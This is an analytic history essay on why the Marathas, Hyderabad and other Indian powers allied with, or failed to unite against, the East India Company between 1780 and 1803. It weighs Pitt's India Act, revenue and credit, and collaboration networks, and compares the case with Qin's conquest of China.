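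On 29 December 1789 Tipu attacked Travancore, a small state in the far south-west under the Company's protection. Nana at once sent Cornwallis specific proposals on behalf of both Poona and Hyderabad. Tipu countered by sending envoys to Poona with a large sum that he owed the Marathas, and a powerful party at court opposed the English treaty. Nana signed it on 1 June 1790, but let Tipu's envoys stay until August in the hope that Tipu would pay for Maratha neutrality. Grant Duff insists that the Marathas never meant to break their word to the English and only wanted the money.

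Mahadji Sindhia also offered to join, on terms that Cornwallis thought too high.

| Court | What it feared | What it asked for | What the Company agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poona | Tipu, who had just broken a peace | Land from Mysore, and help in taking it | Equal shares of all conquests; two battalions at cost price; joint defence if Tipu attacked again after the war |
| Hyderabad | The Marathas first, then Tipu | The same, and a guarantee that would cover the Marathas | The same as Poona, and a private assurance of protection |
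| Sindhia | Attacks on his northern lands while his army was away | Two battalions, and a guarantee of those lands | Nothing, and he stayed out |

The Nizam delayed his final agreement until July while he pressed for the guarantee. He said he needed protection while his troops were away. Grant Duff thought he wanted the British to intervene in his dispute over the Maratha revenue claims, which he could not pay. Cornwallis refused to put such a guarantee in the treaty because it would have offended Poona. But on 31 May he authorised John Kennaway, his envoy at Hyderabad, to tell the Nizam that so long as he kept his engagements the Company would defend him "against attacks from any quarter whatever". This is probably the "indirect guarantee" that the Nizam accepted, according to Wilks's *Historical Sketches of the South of India* (1817). It addressed his fear for the duration of the war but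 left open whether the Company would protect him afterwards.

So both courts bargained carefully about their neighbours. The best evidence that they were also wary of the Company comes from early 1791, when the Maratha general Hari Pant met the Nizam at Pangal. Grant Duff, who used Hari Pant's despatches, records that the two agreed to follow the treaty only far enough to humble Tipu without destroying his power. They wanted Mysore to survive as a counterweight, but it is harder to tell against whom. Poona may have had the Company in mind, but the Nizam had at least as much use for a Mysore that could distract the Marathas.

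### How a British law could reassure an Indian ruler

Pitt's India Act declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the wish and honour of the British nation. A governor-general needed authority from London to declare war on an Indian state, make a treaty for such a war, or promise to defend one Indian state against another. He could act without it only if someone attacked, or was about to attack, British territory or an ally of the Company.

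An Indian ruler thinking of joining the Company had to worry about what it would do after a victory. The more it won with his help, the better able it would be to attack him next, and it could easily promise to leave him alone whether or not it meant to. Oak and Swamy argue in their 2012 article that the Act made such promises more credible. It limited the Company's scope for unprovoked war and changed how the Company behaved, so rulers acting in their own interest could reasonably take its side. The governor-general in 1790 also had a personal reason for caution, because Parliament was then prosecuting his predecessor, Warren Hastings.

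The claim was broader at first. The 2009 version of *Commitment and Conquest* begins with the point that the Company's military strength was "a mixed blessing", since it could have driven its rivals to unite. It argues that they failed to do so because they could trust the Company's promises more than one another's. The 2010 version accepts the usual explanations, the Company's strength and the rulers' distrust of one another, as correct but incomplete, and calls the Company's credibility imperfect but essential. The 2012 article concentrates on one war and identifies what made the Company's promises credible and when.

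These changes made the argument easier to test but narrower. An Act of 1784 cannot explain why the Nizam joined the Company against Haidar Ali in 1766. It also cannot explain why he and the Marathas wanted to fight Tipu, since they had already fought him in 1786 without British help. At most it explains why they were willing to let the Company share in the victory.

The comparison of promises from 2009 still matters for 1790, and Tipu's conduct after the peace of 1787 supports it. But Indian rulers had ways of backing their word. Under the Treaty of Salbai, printed in *Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* (2024), a collection of the Company's treaties, Mahadji Sindhia was guarantor between the Company and the Peshwa. If either broke the treaty, he was to join the other against the offender. Tipu asked the Nizam for a marriage, and in 1792 he handed over two of his sons as hostages. The rulers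 of the Deccan could have used guarantors, marriages or hostages with one another, so if they trusted the Company more, it was not because they had no way to back their promises to each other.

Some evidence suggests that the Act changed the Company's behaviour. In 1786 Cornwallis's predecessor, John Macpherson, offered the Marathas troops for their war with Tipu. Cornwallis withdrew the offer soon after he arrived, and told London that "respect for the legislature" had obliged him to. In 1787 he turned down Nana's alliance. After taking Guntur he promised to pay the Nizam's tribute regularly, which the Company had long failed to do. Nana and the Nizam could have noticed the change from these actions, even without knowing British law.

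Two things weaken this evidence. *History of Tipu Sultan* describes Cornwallis trying to form a coalition with the Marathas and the Nizam against Tipu in October 1787, about when Grant Duff describes him declining one. If that is right, the Act restrained him less than his letters suggest. The Company was also short of money. *The History of India* puts the debt left by the wars of the early 1780s at 60 million rupees, with army and civil pay badly in arrears. The Company would have avoided wars for a while even without the Act. The reason for its restraint would have mattered to an ally, because restraint caused by a shortage of money would end once the Company's finances recovered.

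### Promises not to attack and promises to defend

The Act restricted the Company's guarantees as well as its wars. This made it easier to believe that the Company would not attack a friendly ruler, but harder to believe that it would protect him. Oak and Swamy's explanation therefore fits the Marathas at Poona, who mainly needed a promise that the Company would not attack them, better than the Nizam of Hyderabad, who wanted protection and had the most to lose if the Company stood aside.

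The Nizam found this out quickly. In 1793 he wanted to resist Tipu's claim to tribute from Kurnool, a small state between their territories, and offered to take over the payments himself if Tipu could prove the debt. Cornwallis advised him to drop the matter, writing that the allies had taken what they wanted from Tipu at the peace and had no right to ask for more. Though fair to Tipu, this advice gave the Nizam no help. In 1795 the Company refused to help him against the Marathas at Kharda, and Wilks records that he accused the English of a breach of faith. The assurance of 1790 gave him some grounds for this, though Cornwallis had tied it to the war with Tipu. The Company had also promised in the Treaty of Salbai not to help any Indian power at war with the Peshwa, so it could not have defended the Nizam without breaking that promise.

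### The letter of July 1789

Cornwallis had meanwhile found a way round the Act. When Mir Abdul Kasim reached Calcutta and asked him to carry out the treaty of 1768, Cornwallis wanted the Nizam's friendship, but the Act barred him from making a new treaty. He also could not simply revive the old one, because it called Haidar Ali a usurper and promised the Nizam part of Mysore, and the Company had since recognised both Haidar and Tipu as lawful rulers.

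Cornwallis therefore wrote the Nizam a letter, dated 7 July 1789, and declared it as binding as a treaty. On paper it only clarified the agreement of 1768. Cornwallis promised that the Company would honour those terms if it ever came to possess the Mysore territory in question. The Nizam could also have the two battalions whenever he asked for them, provided that he did not use them against the Company's allies. Cornwallis listed those allies by name, including the Marathas but leaving out Tipu, with whom the Company had been at peace since 1784.

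Tipu took the letter as an offensive alliance against him, but *The History of India* says he had been preparing to attack Travancore long before he heard of the letter, and this may well be true. Grant Duff, who did not admire Tipu, still thought the letter "more objectionable than an avowed defensive alliance".

The letter is a problem for Oak and Swamy whoever caused the war. Any court that learned of it could see that a peace treaty and an Act of Parliament had not stopped a governor-general from lending out troops for use against a neighbour, once he left that neighbour's name off a list. The omission favoured Nana and the Nizam in 1789, but nothing guaranteed that the next list would include them. The Act probably did carry some weight with Cornwallis, since he took some trouble to keep within its wording and held back from an open alliance until Tipu attacked. But Henry Dundas, the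 minister whom *The History of India* calls the Act's author, had begun to consider it a mistake and wanted the closest possible alliance with the Marathas.

The exception for defending allies also grew with every ally the Company acquired. Travancore had little military importance, but an attack on it gave Cornwallis lawful grounds for war against the strongest state in the south. A subsidiary ally on a disputed frontier could give a later governor-general the same grounds.

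### The settlement of 1792

During the war the Company kept its promises well. Tipu tried several times in 1791 to open talks with it alone, and Cornwallis answered that he would negotiate only together with his allies. In January 1792 Cornwallis wrote, in a letter printed in The Gazette, that he had drawn up his latest reply to Tipu with Hari Pant and Mir Alam (the new name of Mir Abdul Kasim). In 1782, by contrast, Poona had made peace and left Mysore to fight on.

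The allies were less reliable. One Maratha army besieged the fortress of Dharwar for twenty-nine weeks, then left, hoping to seize the rich district of Bednur, and reached Tipu's capital, Seringapatam, only after the armistice. Cornwallis complained that the Nizam's cavalry would not leave his camp and that its horses ate the forage his bullocks needed. He blamed the cavalry for much of the hunger that forced him to abandon his first advance on the capital in May 1791.

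Under the Treaty of Seringapatam in 1792, Tipu gave up half his territory and agreed to pay about 30 million rupees (very roughly £3m), more than a year's revenue. Each ally received land yielding about 4 million rupees a year. The treaty of 1790 allowed the Company to keep whatever it had captured before its allies began fighting, but it did not insist on this.

We cannot tell from the terms whether the allies worried about relative gains or simply wanted land. Both got an equal share, which a ruler worried about relative gains should have demanded. But a ruler who simply wanted land would have been just as content to get an equal share for less than equal work.

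The shares were equal in revenue but not in military value. The Marathas and the Nizam took districts to the north, near their own borders. The Company took Malabar and Coorg to the west of Mysore, and the Baramahal and Dindigul to the east and south-east. Tipu almost went back to war over Coorg, which he compared to one of the gates of his capital. A Company army had marched through it the year before. The allies had preserved Mysore, as they agreed at Pangal, but left it poor and open to attack from two sides, and in 1799 its capital fell within three months. If the allies were short-sighted, it was arguably more in accepting a division by revenue than in joining the war.

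### A missed legal order?

*A Thwarted "Westphalian Moment" in South Asia* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of the alliance. The title refers to the European peace of 1648, which people often treat as the start of a system of equal, sovereign states. The chapter points out that the three powers signed a treaty on equal terms, justified the war by citing Tipu's treaty violation and expansion, and ruled out a separate peace. They then negotiated jointly and left Tipu on his throne, with something like a balance of power in mind. On this reading, they already shared enough legal principles to form a "family of nations" but missed the chance to do so.

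The conduct of the peace talks supports this, but what happened next supports it much less. The treaty of 1790 obliged the three to unite if Tipu attacked any of them again, but left the details for later. After the war Cornwallis circulated a draft under which no party had to help another until it was convinced that the other's cause was just and that conciliation had failed. According to Briggs, the Marathas would sign only if the others helped them collect a share of the revenue from Tipu's lands, and the Nizam wanted British support over Kurnool. The plan collapsed. Other British accounts blame the Marathas alone, but Briggs's version seems fairer to them.

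Even a signed guarantee would have offered little protection. Each party could decide for itself whether it owed help, and the agreement covered attacks by Tipu, while the Nizam mainly feared the Marathas. It would not have stopped the Marathas from fighting him at Kharda.

If the legal-order reading is right, the Indian allies helped to make and uphold the rules that protected them. In Oak and Swamy's account, the protection came from a British law, which Parliament could change and ministers could reinterpret without consulting anyone in Poona or Hyderabad. The years after 1792 seem to fit Oak and Swamy's account better.

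### A reasonable decision that ended badly

Parliament renewed the restriction on wars of conquest in 1793, so it was still law when Wellesley fought Mysore and the Marathas. Collins, in *Imperial expansionism Mysore 1798–99*, quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who complained in 1808 that the British had described every war of the previous thirty years as the last one. A rule against unprovoked war restrains very little if a governor-general can find a provocation for each war. Punishing him afterwards also does not restore an allied ruler's independence. London eventually recalled Wellesley, but the Company kept most of the land he had taken.

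Nana could not have known this in 1790. Hastings was on trial (the Lords acquitted him in 1795), Cornwallis had turned down one alliance and withdrawn another offer, and revolutionary France had not yet given British ministers a new reason to fear Tipu's French connections. Trusting the Company's restraint on this evidence was a misjudgement like that of Che, Huang and Lim's bystanders, who reason correctly from what they can see. Oak and Swamy would say that the promise was credible at the time. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a promise that is credible when made can lose its credibility within a decade.

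An ally could choose well and still lose in the end. Suppose that two rulers each value their independence at 200 and their share of Mysore at 40, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything within fifteen years even if nobody helps the Company. Each ruler who helps it raises that risk by 8 percentage points for both of them. The table shows what each ruler can expect on average.

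| | The other ally refuses | The other ally joins |
|---|---|---|
| He refuses | 140 | 124 |
| He joins | 149 | 130 |

He does better by joining, whatever the other does. But if both join, each has a 46 per cent chance of ruin and expects 130, when both could have had 140 by staying out. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Oak and Swamy can be right about the rulers even if the alliance was bad for them. Two far-sighted courts could each have judged their own danger from the Company correctly and still helped it to a victory that left both less safe, because neither had a reason to count the danger it was creating for the other. To do better, they needed an agreement with each other about the Company. The closest they came was the understanding at Pangal, which limited how much of Mysore they would help to destroy but not what the Company gained.

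## Money, local partners and whether a united front would have won

Even if Nana Fadnavis and the Nizam had agreed to leave Mysore alone in 1790, the Company might have beaten them all later. An alliance could have saved the Indian states only if they were strong enough together and their own people would fight for them. Roy doubts that they were strong enough, because only the Company had growing revenue, credit and a standing army to keep fighting for decades. Paul MacDonald's *Embedded authority* (2017) gives reason to doubt their people's loyalty, because outside powers often rule through ties to local intermediaries.

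### Revenue, credit and soldiers

Every large state in India spent heavily on war. Roy puts the military's share of revenue at 81 per cent for the Company in 1796–97, about 80 per cent for the Peshwa around 1780, and between 40 and 80 per cent for Mysore in 1799. The Company stood out because its revenue kept growing while it fought. Mughal India had yielded about £38m in 1707–09, but in 1800 all the states of India, including the Company, collected only £22m to £29m. At least £9m a year had stopped reaching any government, so the Company's gains explain only part of the revenue the Indian states lost.

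Richer land explains part of the Company's advantage. In figures from 1853, which are more uniform than the earlier ones, its Bengal territories yielded £72 of revenue per square mile, against £24 in Mysore and £19 in Hyderabad. A poor district can need as many tax collectors and policemen as a rich one, so the Company kept more of what it raised.

But the nawabs of Bengal had ruled the same rich land and still lost it. They depended on landlords to collect taxes. When a landlord failed to pay, they usually sent an officer with armed men, but he rarely lost his estate. The Company made estates easier to sell, auctioned those whose owners fell behind, and set up courts that protected the buyers' titles. It extended this system across Bengal in 1793. Revenue rose from about £2m under the last nawabs to more than £5m some 25 years after the Company took over. Roy attributes the whole increase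 to taking more from landlords rather than to better harvests.

Indian rulers tended to pay commanders with land and the right to tax it, so each war left them less money for the next. When some Company officers crossed Maratha territory in 1798, local chiefs stopped them every few miles to demand a toll, even though they had a Maratha pass, according to Open Magazine's *The Birth of Modern India*, a review of a later book by Roy. Tipu Sultan tried to collect taxes directly from cultivators, but he had to rely on hereditary village officers whom he distrusted and could not remove. Roy suggests that the Company found reform easier because it was an outsider and had no hereditary commanders who expected a share of power.

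The Company also borrowed more. It raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, so it was competing with its rivals for the same lenders, at interest rates roughly twice those in London. Its debt rose from 120 per cent of revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809. If its revenue was about £7m and £10m in those years, which fits Roy's figures for nearby dates, it borrowed well over £1m a year in between, or about a third of the Peshwa's entire revenue. Interest and repayments had taken about a third of the Peshwa's net income in the 1760s. The Company's interest and repayments fell from nearly 20 per cent of its revenue to 12 per cent in the decade of the last Maratha war.

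The Company used this money to hire full-time soldiers under a single command. By the early nineteenth century, a soldier in its Madras army could retire on half pay after 22 years. Indian rulers relied increasingly on irregular cavalry, who owned their horses and got no compensation if they lost them, and on commanders who paid for their own troops. When a battle began to go badly, some commanders left to save their men, which made defeat more likely for the rest. This is a collective-action problem within one army, and an alliance of several such armies would probably have made it worse.

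The evidence for this is lopsided because the Company kept regular accounts for Parliament, while Indian public accounts are scarce and hard to read. Roy treats the difference as a sign of how unevenly states organised their finances, but it is a weak sign because a conquered state's records are also less likely to survive.

Mysore is the hardest case for Roy's claim that only the Company combined growing revenue with successful war. A book reviewed in *India Great Divergence* (2019) uses Indian and British archives to argue that Mysore and Gujarat might have achieved sustained economic growth if the Company had not hindered them. Mysore's revenue more than tripled between 1770 and 1792, growing faster than Bengal's, though Roy attributes the increase to conquest. Mysore's later poverty mostly resulted from its defeat by three allied powers, so it cannot explain that defeat.

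### Winning over people instead of states

MacDonald studies hierarchy in world politics, in which one state has some authority over another. He argues that this authority depends less on written rules than on manipulation and informal practice. A dominant power benefits from access (its own contacts inside another society) and from brokerage (a position between groups that have few other ways to deal with each other). For India, he draws on research about the market for hired soldiers, the great banking firms, and the agents who traded and interpreted for Company officials (*banians* in Calcutta and *dubashes* in Madras).

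His earlier book, *Networks of Domination* (2014), compares British expansion in India, South Africa and Nigeria, and also considers the American occupation of Iraq. It argues that conquerors did best where they could recruit collaborators and exploit divisions among local elites, and that military superiority alone explains much less of their success. India fits this argument well. The Company had traded there for a century and a half before Plassey, and when it moved against the nawab of Bengal it had help from Mir Jafar and from Jagat Seth, the nawab's court banker. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar, whom Roy quotes, called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle".

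This makes divide and conquer cheaper than in the models of separate offers. In the earlier example of three states, the Company had to pay more than 10 to keep one of them out of the fight. But suppose this state's army depends on one general, who would personally lose only 1 if the Company won. The Company can then pay the general a little more than 1 and ignore his ruler. Bonds and treaties between rulers would not prevent this, because the general has not signed them.

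The war of 1803 is a good test, because the Company tried to draw men away from Sindhia's army. Pemble (1976) notes in *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War* that most officers in Sindhia's European-style brigades were British or had British fathers, citing their French general, Perron. Lord Wellesley offered to provide for British officers who left Sindhia's service, and many did. Perron himself surrendered to the Company within weeks. In 1804 General Lake, the Company's commander in the north, enlisted some Maratha gunners.

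Winning over the officers weakened Sindhia, but his brigades did not collapse, and the Company still had to fight them. According to a deserter, one brigade had only fifteen of its possible twenty-six officers. Pemble nevertheless concludes that the Marathas were competent in their new style of fighting and that the British victory was "hard won". He rejects the older view that they lost because they had given up their traditional cavalry warfare, and thinks they would have been defeated much more heavily if they had kept to it.

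The Company used similar methods after its victories. *Pacification and Patronage in the Maratha Deccan, 1803–1818* (2016) describes how it gave patronage to loyal notables and mobile war bands, borrowed troops from allied princes, and used go-betweens to persuade hostile garrisons and brigands to disband. Notables who cooperated gained a privileged place under British rule.

Alliance theory mostly treats a state as a single actor with one set of interests. But if a ruler's bankers, soldiers and officials could each make their own arrangements with the Company, asking whether "Hyderabad" or "Sindhia" balanced against it leaves out many of the people who decided the outcome. An alliance between two rulers would then have been only as strong as each ruler's control over his own army and lenders.

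Rulers' choices still mattered a great deal. When Holkar went home in 1803, he took a whole army out of the war, which no offer to individual officers had achieved. Mysore's leadership was not divided, as Roy points out, and the Company defeated it with the help of neighbouring states. Roy also doubts that bankers decided much by themselves. Indian states depended on private lenders as heavily as the Company did, and he thinks bankers backed governments that were already stable.

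### Did Indians prefer the Company?

Roy, in *An Economic History of India 1707–1857*, argues that the empire grew mainly through alliances and was "not an invasion". He thinks the Company came to power because many Indians distrusted one another more than they distrusted the British. Merchants had the strongest reasons to side with the Company. In the 1740s many traders and bankers fled the warring inland states for Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, and the bankers of Benares later declared their support for the Company several times. Roy adds that Indian allies ceded much of the land the Company gained.

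Roy aims this partly at the popular historians William Dalrymple and Shashi Tharoor. Dalrymple calls the conquest a "supreme act of corporate violence" and, as quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *An Epic Struggle for Mastery of a Subcontinent*, "the most extraordinary corporate takeover in history". Roy replies that if the Company won by greed and trickery, its rivals must have been too honest or too stupid to do the same. He cites the Maratha raids on Bengal as evidence that the rivals were not so innocent.

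The historian Jon Wilson objects for a different reason, stressing the violence the British used to conquer and keep India, according to another review in Open Magazine. He also describes the empire as anxious and chaotic, and Reviews in History reports his finding that conquered land often did not simply come under the Company's authority. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the population wanted the Company to rule. The long effort to pacify the Maratha Deccan supports Wilson on this point, although the Company also found partners there.

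Roy's evidence is stronger for merchants than for Indians in general. The migration of the 1740s is the most convincing part, since the migrants were risking their own money. But they were choosing safety in three fortified towns, when the Company ruled little else. The bankers of Benares had an obvious motive to praise a government already in power. The nawab of Awadh's cession of half his country in 1801 doesn't prove consent either, because Wellesley pressed him to make it. Roy himself calls the partnership between merchants and the Company unstable and full of suspicion outside the cities the Company ruled. Still, a coalition of rulers needed loans, and the people who could supply them were among those with the most to gain from a Company victory.

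### Could a united front have won?

Roy's figures allow a rough comparison of the Company with the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad. They do not cover every power in 1780 or 1803, so most of the revenue estimates below assume that revenue changed steadily between the nearest dates with known figures. Hyderabad's estimates are little more than guesses, because its nearest dates are 1707–09 and 1853.

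| | Revenue about 1780 | Troops about 1780 | Revenue about 1803 | Troops about 1803 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathas (Peshwa's revenue only) | £4–5m | 56,000 | £3.5–4m | 50,000 at Assaye; perhaps 150,000 in all |
| Mysore | £1.4–1.7m | 45,000, and 40,000 irregulars | £0.4m | No independent army |
| Hyderabad | £1.5–2.8m | No estimate | £1.5–2.8m | No estimate; British-commanded force in its territory |
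| The three together | £7–9.5m | Over 100,000 | £5.5–7m | Perhaps 150,000 |
| The Company | £4.5–5m | 35,000 | £8–9m | 153,000 (1808) |

The most important uncertainty is in the Maratha revenue figures, which leave out what Sindhia, Holkar and Bhonsle kept for themselves. Two estimates from the period put the revenue of all the Marathas at £12m in 1792 and £16m in 1800, which would make them alone richer than the Company. Roy thinks these estimates hugely exaggerate what the Marathas could collect in northern India. The troop numbers are no more reliable. Roy takes the Company's 35,000 from a history of the Wadgaon campaign, but only a few thousand men marched on Poona, so the figure must cover a much larger part of the Company's forces. He also estimates that the Marathas never brought more than a third of their supposed total to any one battle.

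Unity could plausibly have changed the result around 1780. The three powers had perhaps one and a half times the Company's revenue and nearly three times its soldiers. The coalition that fought recovered most of the lost Maratha land, even though Hyderabad and Nagpur did almost nothing. With their help, it might have taken Madras and confined the Company to Bengal and a few ports. A long war would also have hurt the Company's credit, since Indian lenders had little reason to lend to the losing side.

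Driving the Company out of India altogether would have been much harder. The nawab of Bengal captured Calcutta in 1756, and Clive retook it from the sea about six months later. No Indian coalition had a fleet that could stop another seaborne attack like this, though the French, who were at war with Britain from 1778 to 1783, might have supplied one.

The war of 1790 was probably the last good opportunity for a united front. If the Marathas and Hyderabad had joined Tipu, the three would have had a combined revenue of about £8m to £10m a year, against £6m to £7m for the Company. By 1803 the Company was ahead of all three on these figures, and Mysore, Hyderabad and the Peshwa had already accepted its protection. The other Maratha chiefs could still have fought together. The Company found it hard and costly to beat them separately, so together they might have won a tolerable peace. They were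 unlikely to end its hold on Bengal, which paid for its wars.

Bengal's importance suggests a reply to Roy. The province yielded £5.8m in 1795, and the Company's total revenue five years later was £8m. Without Bengal, the Company would have had about £2m, half as much as the Peshwa. It won the province at Plassey and Buxar while the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore stayed out of the fighting, so the wealth that later made it so hard to beat came partly from Indian disunity. On this view, alliances still matter, and Roy's argument explains why the failure to unite early was so damaging.

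Roy can answer that the nawabs held Bengal before the Company and still lost. The province yielded only £2.6m in 1764, and the Company's tax reforms produced most of the later increase. If revenue there had stayed at that level, the Company would have had about £5m in 1800, only slightly more than the Peshwa. The Company needed both the province and the reforms, but it had to take Bengal before it could reform the taxes there.

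The best time to unite was therefore probably before 1765, when the Company looked least dangerous. The Marathas were the obvious power to help defend Bengal, but their defeat at Panipat had just crippled them, and people in Bengal remembered them mainly as the army that had plundered the province in the 1740s.

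## How often balancing fails in other state systems

The more often conquerors succeed in other state systems, the more likely it is that Indian rulers failed to stop the Company for general reasons rather than reasons specific to India. Political scientists long assumed that conquerors usually fail, largely because they studied modern Europe, where the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all provoked coalitions and failed to dominate the continent.

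### Eight older systems

Balance-of-power theory was built to explain Europe, so it needs testing elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) does this, and the introduction to a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), sets out the cases and definitions. The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (twice), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The Indian case runs from about 600 to 232 BC, when the Mauryan Empire absorbed the kingdoms and republics of the north, long before any European company arrived.

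Kaufman and colleagues call a system balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and hierarchical if one state dominates most of the system politically and militarily. They define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy. By that definition, Hyderabad was under the Company's hegemony from about 1800, although it kept its ruler, its court and most of its land.

Under their strict definition, a state balances only if it is trying to check a power that might come to dominate the whole system. If it joins that power against a neighbour, it is bandwagoning, however frightening the neighbour is. If the Company was already the state most likely to dominate India, this definition would rule out Walt's reading of the war of 1790, in which the Nizam was balancing against Tipu.

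They report that the outcome in their cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". That alone would refute the claim that balances always form, but they also ask whether states tried to balance and were overwhelmed. After reviewing four books on the subject, Daniel Nexon similarly concludes in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. He recommends studying attempts to balance separately from whether a balance results. In his own summary, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he allows that a weaker theory might survive if it stopped predicting the result. India around 1780 fits the weaker theory well, since several rulers tried seriously to check the Company but no lasting balance followed.

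The book's introduction lists possible reasons why balancing fails, for its contributors to test. Some are familiar, such as free-riding and a conqueror's offers to individual opponents. Three others are relevant to India in ways the alliance theories do not cover.

States may not know which of several ambitious powers is the main danger, and by resisting one they may help another. In the 1740s and 1750s the Marathas looked far more likely than the Company to dominate India. The coalition that beat them at Panipat was balancing successfully, but it also removed an obstacle to the Company in Bengal.

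Newcomers can also restore a balance of power. Russia and later the United States entered the European system from its edges and helped to stop whichever state was strongest at the centre. Indian rulers who brought the Company into their wars with the Marathas or Mysore were using it in much the same way. But the Company itself became the conqueror, and France, the only other outsider able to offset it, could not get enough troops past the British navy.

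The third cause is whether conquest makes the conqueror stronger. Some empires spend more on holding new land than they collect from it. Others, like the Company in Bengal, collect enough tax from it to pay for the next war, which makes a balance of power much harder to restore.

### How Qin conquered China

Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) gives the fullest account of such a failure. Ancient China was a system of separate states under a Zhou king who, like the later Mughal emperors, had lost the power to command them. Hui starts in 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance against Chu, its southern rival. Balancing worked for the next three centuries. Chu, Jin, Wu, Wei and Qi all tried to dominate the others and failed because of hostile alliances, overexpansion or quarrels at home.

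Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker large states and had lost valuable land to Wei. From 356 BC its rulers copied and extended reforms that other states, especially Wei, had tried first. They replaced nobles with appointed officials, extended administration down to individual households, gave land to registered men and taxed them heavily, and conscripted the whole male population. They rewarded victorious soldiers with land and honours, and punished desertion or surrender with torture or death.

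Qin then went on the attack. Before the reforms it had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95. Its six main opponents knew about the idea of uniting against it, called *hezong*, which travelling advocates promoted. Even so, Qin's 51 wars of expansion met only eight allied responses. The six states fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were doing so. Zhang Yi, a strategist who advised Qin's king, thought a united front was impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money".

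The other states also had some excuse for worrying less about Qin. Qi was at least as strong as Qin until 288 BC, and an alliance crushed Qi only in 284 BC. Hui argues that Qin became the unmistakable threat that year, because no rival of the same size was left. By then Qin had also destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei, and only Zhao could still face it alone.

Qin's separate deals resemble the Company's, though it cheated more openly:

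- **312 BC:** Qin offers Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon its alliance with Qi. (Historians disagree about how large an area this meant.) Chu agrees and receives 6. Its furious king attacks Qin twice and loses badly while Qi looks on.
- **279 BC:** Qin asks Zhao for peace so that it can invade Chu safely. Zhao agrees, and Qin takes the western half of Chu.
- **262–260 BC:** Qin attacks Zhao. After two years without a decision, it bribes officials at Zhao's court to have the commander dismissed, and then destroys his army.
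- **247 BC:** An alliance under a single general, from Wei, drives Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin pays courtiers in Wei to spread a rumour that he wants the throne. The king of Wei dismisses him, and the alliance dissolves.

Some of these stories come from histories compiled under the Han dynasty, which replaced Qin and had little reason to flatter it, so the details may be exaggerated. But the general pattern is a problem for Oak and Swamy's claim that the Company could not have succeeded without credible promises. Qin had a reputation for bad faith, and rulers still made terms with it. Zhao accepted peace 33 years after Chu's humiliation, when it must have known that Qin's promises were unreliable. Perhaps Zhao cared only about the next few years, when Qin would be fighting in the south whatever it had promised. A conqueror that offers an immediate benefit, or is visibly busy elsewhere,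 needs less trust than one that asks a ruler to give up his army in return for protection, as the Company did. The Company may therefore have needed to be more reliable than Qin.

The figures also suggest that alliances were worth forming. Qin won 50 of the 56 wars that it started or had to defend against. Three of the eight alliances beat it. If all eight wars are among the 56, alliances account for half of Qin's six failures but only a seventh of its wars. States may have allied mainly when Qin already looked beatable, which would exaggerate the difference. None of the three victories was decisive. Only the alliance of 247 BC had a unified command, and Qin broke it up by getting its commander dismissed. The Indian coalition of 1779–82 agreed on how to divide tasks but never had a common commander, so its members could stop fighting one at a time even without such a dismissal.

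By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system. According to Hui, the other six states together could no longer match it, though she thinks the outcome stayed open for another ten years. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought the other states had no good choice left. In his view, states that submitted to Qin lost their land piece by piece, while those that helped its victims wore out their armies for neighbours who were about to fall anyway. From 236 BC Qin moved quickly, using bribes to prevent a last alliance, and between 230 and 221 BC it conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi in turn.

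India does not look unusually disunited compared with Qin's rivals. In most of its main wars, the Company faced at least two substantial powers, whereas Qin faced an alliance in fewer than one in six of its wars of expansion. The counts are not strictly comparable, since Hui's count includes many smaller campaigns. But Qin's rivals did no better than the Indian states, even though they shared a written language and a tradition of diplomacy and had stopped several earlier conquerors.

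### Why Europe escaped, and where the Company fits

Hui argues that Europe's escape from conquest needs explaining as much as China's unification under Qin does. Part of the explanation is that early European rulers raised armies and money in ways that weakened them later. They hired mercenaries through private contractors, sold public offices, and borrowed against future taxes until they had little left to collect. France and the Habsburgs could win battles but could seldom hold the territory they took. Hui calls these methods self-weakening expedients and contrasts them with self-strengthening reforms like Qin's, in which a state builds an administration that can raise soldiers and taxes directly from its own people.

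Revolutionary France finally made such reforms, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But France had alarmed the other powers all at once, and it still depended on allies, who supplied about half of the 600,000 men Napoleon took to Russia in 1812. Qin sent an army of the same reported size against Chu and raised all of it at home.

The Company falls between the two. The table applies Hui's comparison to it, using facts from Roy and the treaties.

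| | Qin | Napoleonic France | The Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripts from its own population | Conscripts, with large allied contingents | Paid Indian regulars under European officers |
| Money | Heavy direct taxes | Reformed taxes, but short of cash | Bengal's land tax, and loans raised mostly in India |
| Dependence on allies | Little | Heavy, and they could take their armies home | Heavy at first; later, allies paid for troops that the Company commanded |
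| How dangerous it looked early on | Less than Qi until 288 BC | Unmistakably dangerous | Less than the Marathas in the 1760s |
| Defeated opponents | Killed soldiers in large numbers and annexed the land | Left Prussia and Austria able to rearm | Annexed some land, and left dependent rulers elsewhere |

The third row matters most for India. Hui argues that a conqueror that relies on allies risks their desertion and has to treat defeated states gently, because it may need them later. The subsidiary alliance removed much of the Company's risk of desertion. Prussia and Austria had armies to use when they turned on Napoleon in 1813, but if the Nizam had wanted to turn on the Company in 1803, the best troops in his country would have been on the Company's side.

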